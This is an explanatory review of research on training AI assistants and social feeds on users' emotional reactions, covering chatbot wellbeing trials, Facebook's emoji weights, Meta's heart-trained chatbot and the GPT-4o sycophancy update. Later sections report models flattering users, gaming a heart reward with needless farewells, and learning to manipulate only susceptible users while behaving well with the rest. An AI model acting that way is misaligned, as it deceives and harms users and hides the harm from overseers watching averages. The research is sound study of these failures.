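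In everyday use, most kinds of cue were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, voice users did not clearly show more emotion, and text users showed the most by Fang and colleagues' count. The difference in everyday use therefore probably came from the kind of people who choose to talk aloud to a chatbot. A developer who looked only at ordinary conversations might have concluded that voice itself made people show more emotion.

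Lonelier participants also showed more emotional cues, so affection for the chatbot may indicate that someone was already lonely, whether or not the conversation helped. Phang and colleagues think such cues could be useful signs of how users are doing, but say that their findings do not clearly connect particular cues with harm. Participants also rated their mood after each day's conversation, but the main analyses predicted loneliness and dependence from the type of chatbot, the topic and the time spent, not from these ratings.

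### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

The clearest evidence on whether pleasant conversations with an assistant leave people better off over a month comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy. 89% completed the study.

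The researchers also varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. If h is the model's internal state and v is the vector, the chatbot used

h + λv,

with λ set between −1 and +1. At +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the relationship. At −1, it was cold and formal. At 0, it behaved as usual. Changing one number made the chatbot steadily warmer without making its replies noticeably less coherent.

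On average, people rated the friendlier versions (λ above 0) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100. They also reported a slightly better mood after talking to the friendlier versions, by 2.5 points, adjusted for their mood beforehand. But the friendlier versions' lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder versions more.

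At the end of the month, wellbeing did not differ measurably between users of the friendly and cold versions. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a score for emotional health, which differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects over the month.

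A reward based on users' mood after each conversation would have favoured the friendly chatbot, even though it left people no better off a month later. Such a reward would also have increased users' attachment, since people who talked to the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points). Over the same weeks, they came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

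Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. Gamblers, for example, can keep wanting to gamble while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, who liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder when conversations ended. They estimated that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when people used the friendly version to discuss emotional matters. The pattern doesn't amount to addiction, and 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more.

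In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people at first liked the chatbot more when they discussed personal matters than when they discussed policy, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse than the policy group's (by 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Emotional health was no lower among those who discussed personal matters for a month, but it was higher among those who discussed policy. People who discussed personal matters may therefore have missed a benefit of discussing another topic, rather than being harmed directly. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

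Participants also rated how helpful each conversation was, and these ratings matched the later results better than liking did. People found the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), and the two groups' emotional health was equal at the end. They rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and emotional health was slightly lower in the group that had emotional conversations. Two comparisons can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask users whether an answer helped, separately from whether they enjoyed it.

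The study had limits that could have hidden larger effects. The conversations were short, the study lasted only a month, and participants used Llama 3.1, a much weaker model than today's best. Participants came from the general population, and Kirk and colleagues warn that vulnerable people may respond differently. Everyone spoke to a chatbot at least once, so the study measured the effect of friendliness but not how people would have done without AI.

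No one has yet scored users' smiles, tone of voice or thanks and then tested whether people who reacted more warmly to an answer were better off later because of that answer. A reward based on expressed emotion would rely on that link. Of these trials, Kirk and colleagues asked people about their mood, Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence, and Hall and Hart's late-2026 experiment ended with the conversation.

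### When feeling better is the help

For some requests, the immediate feeling is most of what the user wants. Someone who asks for a joke wants to laugh, and someone kept awake by worry may want to calm down enough to sleep. In these cases L is small, so a reliable sign of that feeling would be good evidence that the assistant had helped. A desire theorist could accept this evidence as readily as a hedonist, since the person got what they asked for.

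Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness and, for some users, may have helped to prevent suicide. Kirk and colleagues note that their results apply to general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not to systems trained to provide therapy. A therapy chatbot might produce lasting benefits by teaching skills that people can use after the conversation ends. If so, relief during the conversation would still be an incomplete measure of how well it worked.

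An emotionally neutral assistant can also leave users worse off. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the neutral voice for a long time each day socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text. The neutral voice also more often failed to offer support than the engaging voice did. Among people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end of the first week, those with the engaging voice were less dependent at the end of the month than those who typed. Training an assistant to ignore users' feelings could therefore make it worse at helping them.

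Relief can be all the benefit a user needs from a conversation one night, but still be part of a habit that harms them over a year. A person who feels calmer after each conversation may stop calling the friend who used to calm them. A detector that scores one conversation at a time would give each one a high score and miss that loss, which the assistant could recognize only if it knew about the friend.

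Personal conversations also seem to carry the most risk that users will rely on an AI's judgement in place of their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of real conversations with AI, looked for exchanges with the potential to disempower users, for instance by leading them to accept the AI's verdict about their own lives. This potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and minimal in those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An assistant trained with a reward based on users' emotions would also learn most from personal conversations, so its training would depend heavily on the users whose gratitude is hardest to interpret.

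## What have recommender systems shown about engagement and wellbeing?

The chatbot trials lasted about a month, but social media companies have spent years using people's reactions to decide what to show them. Their recommender systems learn mostly from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. From 2017, Facebook also gave extra weight to emotional reactions, which is the largest known use of expressed emotion as a target for ranking.

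### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the software estimates how likely they are to react to each available post in various ways, such as liking it, sharing it or replying. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Here P₁ is the probability of the first kind of reaction and w₁ is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go at the top. The probabilities come from data, but somebody at the company has to choose the weights.

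Suppose the software is comparing a friend's holiday photo with a post attacking the town council. The user has a 30% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of clicking the "love" emoji on it. For the attack, the chance of a like is 10% and the chance of an "angry" emoji is 8%. The table below shows how the scores change with the emoji weights if a like is always worth 1 point. Facebook used all of these weights except those in the first row.

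| Weight of an emoji | Holiday photo | Attack on the council |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as a like | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 5 (2017) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 (2018) | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2 for love, 0 for anger (September 2020) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The attack ranks above the photo once an emoji is worth about 2.9 likes. The user's likely reactions to the two posts are the same in every row.

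### Five points for anger

Facebook introduced the love, haha, wow, sad and angry emoji in 2016. It later counted each one as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company's engineers reasoned that an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like, so it shows that the post made a stronger emotional impression. Posts that drew many emoji also tended to keep people on the site.

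In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve users' wellbeing, and expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's documents. Comments, likes and shares had been falling, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The new system gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji and 30 for a substantial comment.

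The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when the company surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage drew comments and emoji, and they produced more of it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80%.

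Facebook counted every emoji reaction as a request for more of the same. Zuckerberg once told a user to click the angry face to show dislike, but doing so made similar posts more likely to appear. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on such posts, so penalising anger while rewarding laughter would not have stopped Facebook from promoting them.

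Staff proposed giving the emoji different weights, but managers hesitated to judge some emotions as better than others. Their caution was reasonable because, as one employee pointed out, posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A negative weight on anger would demote true reports of corruption as well as false ones, much as a reward for smiles would penalise the honest advice about the café. But giving the emoji equal weights was also a judgement, because it treated anger as being as desirable as love.

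Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. This suggests the weight had been causing harm without increasing engagement. But Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, and the published accounts don't report whether anyone's wellbeing improved.

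Reason (2021) objects that critics of the angry emoji ignored the loving one, which had the same weight. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per click, love would contribute 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion, while likes would contribute 63 billion. Anger would therefore account for only a small share of the points. But a ranking depends on how posts compare with each other, and anger was concentrated on particular kinds of post. As the table shows, a small chance of an angry click can be enough to lift one of these above a friend's photo.

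### What the algorithm chose and what users wanted

Facebook's documents show what happened to posts but contain little about how readers felt. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked readers directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X), whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

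Participants then rated both sets in random order, without labels. They judged what emotions each tweet's author was expressing, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the second set also came from accounts participants had chosen to follow, the comparison helps separate the algorithm's effect from their own choices.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the plain list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by 0.22 and 0.23. Readers felt angrier (0.27), and also slightly sadder (0.09), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that companies keep the algorithms that bring people back and that pleasant feelings bring people back. The algorithm seems to have selected for strong feelings of every kind.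 Its choices would have scored better than the plain list on a detector that measured only happiness, but worse on one that measured only anger.

The algorithm's choices conflicted most clearly with readers' preferences on political tweets. Compared with political tweets from the plain list, those the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37), and readers wanted them less (−0.18). Across all tweets, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (0.06). If the ratings were roughly normal, readers would prefer the algorithm's tweet in about 52% of random pairs overall but only 45% of political pairs. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

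Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by these stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers reported the same changes in their own feelings. This is encouraging, although readers rated their feelings and their preferences in one sitting, so a passing mood could have affected both.

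The new feed was also more one-sided. It was less partisan and less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers avoided most of this imbalance by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but they had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked by the algorithm. A platform choosing from millions of posts might get better or worse results.

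Two other projects asked people about their values instead of asking them to rate each post. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and traced the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that re-ranks a person's X feed using weights from a survey of their values. Answering one survey is far less work than rating every post, which matters because platforms always have engagement data but seldom get ratings.

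### One user, two selves

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they really want, so companies can't safely use it to dismiss such results. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can misread their behaviour. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

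In their model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site and gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which then continues to the next item even if the reflective self wants to leave.

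The reflective self is interested in 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. After that, the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. The average number of unwanted items is

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p),

and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two stages together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

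A higher p lengthens the session and reduces welfare, while a higher q lengthens it and increases welfare (as long as v is greater than W). If welfare would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
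| Even more gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too gripping | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company whose users view 19 or 20 items per session can't tell from session length whether they are gaining 20 units of welfare or 1. If the company keeps making the content more gripping, engagement rises until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts.

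Gripping content can also be good for people. Suppose that each item's value rises with its grip, so that v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.90. Welfare then rises with engagement until people view 12 items, where it peaks at about 14.7, so engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to that point. A company that maximises engagement will extend sessions to almost 30 items, by which point welfare has fallen to zero.

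The conclusion depends on treating the reflective self's view as the user's real interest. A hedonist could object that longer sessions would be better if each unwanted item still brought more pleasure than the best alternative use of the time. The model can't show whether the items do, but experiments can test whether people feel better or worse when they use social media less.

### What happens when people use social media less

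For their 2020 paper *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The self-reported wellbeing of those who deactivated it improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept using it.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) examined how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control. The researchers tracked roughly 2,000 American adults' use of six major platforms in 2020 (Hamilton Project, 2026). One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The other intervention let people set limits on their future screen time, and they used social media substantially less. This suggests that some use comes from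 a lack of self-control, since someone with perfect self-control would not need such a limit.

From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If 31% of a session in the two-selves example were unwanted, the user would view 10 wanted items and 4.5 unwanted ones, and welfare would be 5.5 instead of 10. This is only an illustration, because the economists' own model defines self-control problems differently. Participants reported some benefits from cutting down. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate or distract themselves from anxiety.

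A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the others for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook for the full six weeks and by 0.041 for those who deactivated Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but these comparisons were exploratory.

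The effect in the study, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution covered in *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), is small by most standards. If the index is roughly normally distributed, a random person who left Facebook has about a 51.7% chance of scoring better than a random person who stayed. Participants also knew whether they had left, and those who had may have expected to feel better. The study took place in the weeks before a bitter election, when avoiding social media may help more than usual, so the effect could be smaller at quieter times.

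These results are therefore weak evidence that social media makes people miserable, but better evidence against using engagement to measure benefit. If the time people spent on Facebook showed how much good it did them, they should have felt noticeably worse without it, but on average they felt slightly better. Defenders of Facebook can reply that people use it for things a mood index leaves out, such as news and contact with distant relatives. A desire theorist would count these as benefits, but a user's smile would not show them either.

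### Changing the feed instead of leaving it

Deactivation removes good posts along with bad ones, so it can't show whether a different ranking would serve people better. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed, and language models helped reorder, replace or add posts. The first version promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third challenged political stereotypes, the fourth favoured political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the fifth added reliable news.

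Together, the five versions slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties (by 0.027 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038). Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a feed that a platform has tuned for engagement does not always keep people there longest.

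The measures favoured different feeds. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened users' experience by 0.068, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because it displaced posts that people valued. Demoting insults and outrage while promoting constructive posts reduced hostility by about as much (0.042) and did not worsen users' experience by a statistically significant amount. A company that judged feeds only by users' experience would have rejected the added news. If it had looked only at wellbeing, it would have had no reason to choose any of the five feeds.

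The effects may have been small partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or what other people posted. Stray and colleagues also summarise two related experiments on X. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile partisan posts for ten days, and people's feelings towards the opposing party became about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale. According to Milli and colleagues, users kept liking and sharing posts as much as before. In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but no change in hostility between the parties.

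### How far an assistant resembles a feed

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. Facebook's ranking weights also changed what people wrote, but only after publishers and political parties noticed what was spreading. An assistant writes its own replies, so training on users' reactions changes the content directly. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that their party host would be more like a platform if the host could engineer each crisp to maximise consumption. An assistant resembles that host even more than a platform does, because it can write a new reply for each user and adjust it after every message.

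In other ways, reactions to an assistant should be easier to interpret than Facebook's emoji reactions. An angry emoji on a news story usually expresses anger at the events, and the reader may be glad to have learned about them, while an angry message to an assistant is more often about its answer. Facebook's emoji were also public, so people may have chosen them with their friends in mind, whereas few people see what a user types to an assistant.

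Engagement can mean something different with an assistant than with a feed. Someone who spends an hour on a feed may be enjoying it, but an hour spent with an assistant on one spreadsheet formula probably means the assistant keeps getting it wrong. The user also has a natural place to stop, when the formula works. Companionship has no such endpoint, which makes it more like a feed. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, for example, people found the friendlier chatbot more engaging but ended up no better off.

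The biggest difference is that many requests to an assistant have a result the user can check, such as the total from a formula, while scrolling through a feed rarely produces anything to test. The woman with the café plan could not test her answer for months, so when she first read it, she had little more to base her reaction on than someone reading a post does.

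## What happens when a model is optimised for emotional reactions?

Suppose a company records users' smiles, checks months later whether its answers helped, and finds a correlation of 0.3 between smiles and help among answers to the same request. If it then trained its model on smiles, the answers would probably improve at first. But the company measured that correlation on the old model's answers. Training changes the answers, so the correlation may no longer hold.

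### What a weak signal can gain

The simplest way to use a signal is to have the model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Measure help and score in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that both are normally distributed with correlation r. For any answer,

help = r × score + a remainder unrelated to the score.

Choosing the answer with the highest score leaves the part of help that the score doesn't predict at zero on average, so the chosen answer's expected help is the correlation, r, times the expected highest score. The highest of 16 scores averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, the expected gain in help is 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations.

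| Answers to choose from | Average highest score | Gain in help if r = 0.3 | Gain in help if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 3.24 |

On these figures, a developer can make up for a weak signal by choosing from more answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how training on human preferences makes models agree with users' false beliefs, describes n as a measure of optimisation pressure, because a larger n selects answers from further into the tail of the scores. The figures depend on the correlation being the same in the tail. Fewer than one answer in 1,000 scores at least 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that had checked its signal on a few hundred answers would probably not have seen one.

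### How a valid signal turns misleading

Training can also change how much answers differ from one another, and this can reverse the signal even if users react exactly as before. Suppose that both help and flattery affect the signal and the user's welfare:

signal = 0.3 × help + 0.9 × flattery + noise

welfare = help − 0.2 × flattery

Users react three times as strongly to flattery as to help, and flattery does them a little harm. If help and flattery vary independently, the covariance between signal and welfare is

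0.3 × (variance of help) − 0.18 × (variance of flattery).

When this covariance is positive, answers with higher scores tend to be better for the user. If both variances are 1, the covariance is +0.12, so the signal passes the company's test. Suppose training then leads the model to try lavish praise in some answers, which doubles the variance of flattery. The covariance becomes 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and answers with higher scores tend to be worse for the user.

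If the noise has a variance of 0.1, the correlation between the signal and welfare falls from 0.12 to −0.04. Picking the answer with the highest signal out of 16 would have raised welfare by 0.21 of the original standard deviation of help before the change, but would lower it by 0.08 afterwards.

The same reversal can happen because the assistant improves. Once nearly all its answers are competent, the amount of help varies less between answers, and most of the differences in users' reactions come from flattery. In this example, the covariance turns negative when the variance of help drops below 0.6, even if the variance of flattery stays at 1.

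Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If answers are normally distributed, maximising the formula given earlier, E[r] − γ · D_KL, changes average welfare by the covariance divided by γ. A larger γ shrinks this change but can't turn a loss into a gain.

A signal validated on old answers may therefore be unreliable for new ones. A developer would have to measure both reactions and outcomes for the new model's answers after each round of training.

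### Training on hearts

Meta experimented with optimising its chatbot, a real product, for the hearts that users add to its messages. Users add hearts deliberately, so a heart is closer to a Facebook emoji than to a smile, but it still expresses a feeling. Han and colleagues collected a million messages, chosen so that a tenth had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict hearts from the text of the conversation. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The two messages came from different conversations, so the model may have been recognising cheerful conversations as well as likeable answers.

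Users who add a heart have seen only one answer, so the team tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without comparisons. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers, discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at identifying the preferred answer was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs. The small drop is encouraging, but every label still came from someone who had compared two answers, unlike users who add a heart.

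Meta also tested the reward model on ten versions of the chatbot. The model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users added hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the test did not cover answers optimised for them.

The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. The training also rewarded all three for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

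| Weight on hearts | Messages with a heart | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (up 9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (up 28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Training raised the reward model's average score by 18% and 33%, and the real increases in hearts were close enough to these figures that chance could explain the difference. But helpfulness fell as hearts rose, even though Han and colleagues had found that the two were generally positively correlated. Some of the loss may reflect training effort that went into hearts instead of helpfulness.

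The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so it doesn't measure welfare either. Its zero point is arbitrary, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, and the loss at the lower weight is barely noticeable.

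Saying goodbye earned the model reward because people often add a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, a model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. A reward for time spent would probably have taught the model to keep people talking, so a reward's side effects depend on when users give the signal.

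Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users sometimes gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues judged it likely to be useful only for tone or style. It also penalised appropriate refusals, because people seldom give them hearts.

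Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. This links hearts to engagement, but the study didn't measure whether users were better off.

### Pleasant conversations and finished tasks

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes LUSTER, a system that helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant. Simulated users had definite goals, so a program could check whether LUSTER had supplied the right information and made the booking.

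At each turn, LUSTER generated several replies, and the simulator scored the user's reaction to each as +1, 0 or −1. Each reply's reward was its score minus the average for that turn, divided by the standard deviation. If four replies scored 1, 0, 0 and −1, for example, their rewards would be +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. This method compares reactions to different replies to the same message. A separate reward depended on whether the system completed the task.

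The researchers trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, and tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment is the average reaction, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Reward | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
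| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, the sentiment reward made simulated users happier, but the system completed fewer of their tasks. With Phi, user sentiment and task completion both improved. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on sentiment alone is unstable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Another possible explanation is that Phi started out worse at the tasks, so getting better at them was still a good way to please users. In both models, the sentiment reward led to more replies that left out or invented details.

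Using both rewards gave the highest task success with each model, but most of the improvement came from the task reward. The gain over rewarding task success alone was only 1.1 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 for Phi, which could easily be chance.

About 100 people each tried the jointly trained Llama system and a version without emotion labels or rewards. They rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5 with the jointly trained system and 4.05 with the other, and 91% and 88% said they had got all the information they needed. The samples are too small to establish such small differences. But the jointly trained system did ask clarifying questions more often, in 73% of conversations instead of 53%, which probably helped with the tasks. It also ended 22% of conversations warmly instead of 10%, which resembles Meta's farewells.

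### Thumbs up for a flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

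The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Someone can resent an answer and still give it a thumbs up, so ratings ought to be a better guide than emotional reactions to whether the answer helped. If training on ratings can push a model towards flattery, training on emotional reactions probably can too. But OpenAI's update is weak evidence about either signal, because it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

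The failure of the tests before release is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It had measured that response through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which were much the same reactions that the training had rewarded. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them. Han and colleagues also read the replies, which is how they noticed the farewells.

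### Users who are easy to please

An average reaction can also hide harm to a small group. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

Training would favour manipulating only the susceptible users because this can produce the highest average score. Suppose all 100 users score an honest answer at +0.5, while 2 of them score a manipulative answer at +1 and the other 98 at −1. Honesty with everyone gives an average of 0.50, and manipulating everyone gives −0.96. Manipulating only the 2 susceptible users and being honest with the rest gives 0.51, the highest of the three. That is just 0.01 more than honesty with everyone, so a company watching the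 average would see nothing unusual.

To do this, a model must be able to tell users apart. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who asks whether a delusional idea is true. The message includes summaries of past conversations, one of which shows whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The model is rewarded for agreeing with trusting users, but its answers to sceptical users have to meet reasonable criteria. The researchers optimise the model's written instructions instead of its weights, to find out whether people can read in them what the model has learned to exploit. Real assistants may also have access to past conversations. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

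More capable models may be better at this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic. The survey attributes the difference to the larger models' greater skill at inferring a user's biases rather than to a lack of knowledge.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley-faces

People already disagreed two decades earlier about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines whose basic motive was human happiness. He thought rules for such machines would always be ambiguous, and wanted to give them safe values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what those machines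 had learned as the reward for more intelligent ones.

Besides counting smiles, the machines in Hibbard's proposal would learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as rewards. Hibbard warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. If four people rate their happiness at 8, 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. Hibbard preferred that machines act like a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention where it is needed.

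Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, replied that such a machine could satisfy its reward without improving anyone's life. In a draft chapter from 2006, he asked whether it would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do.

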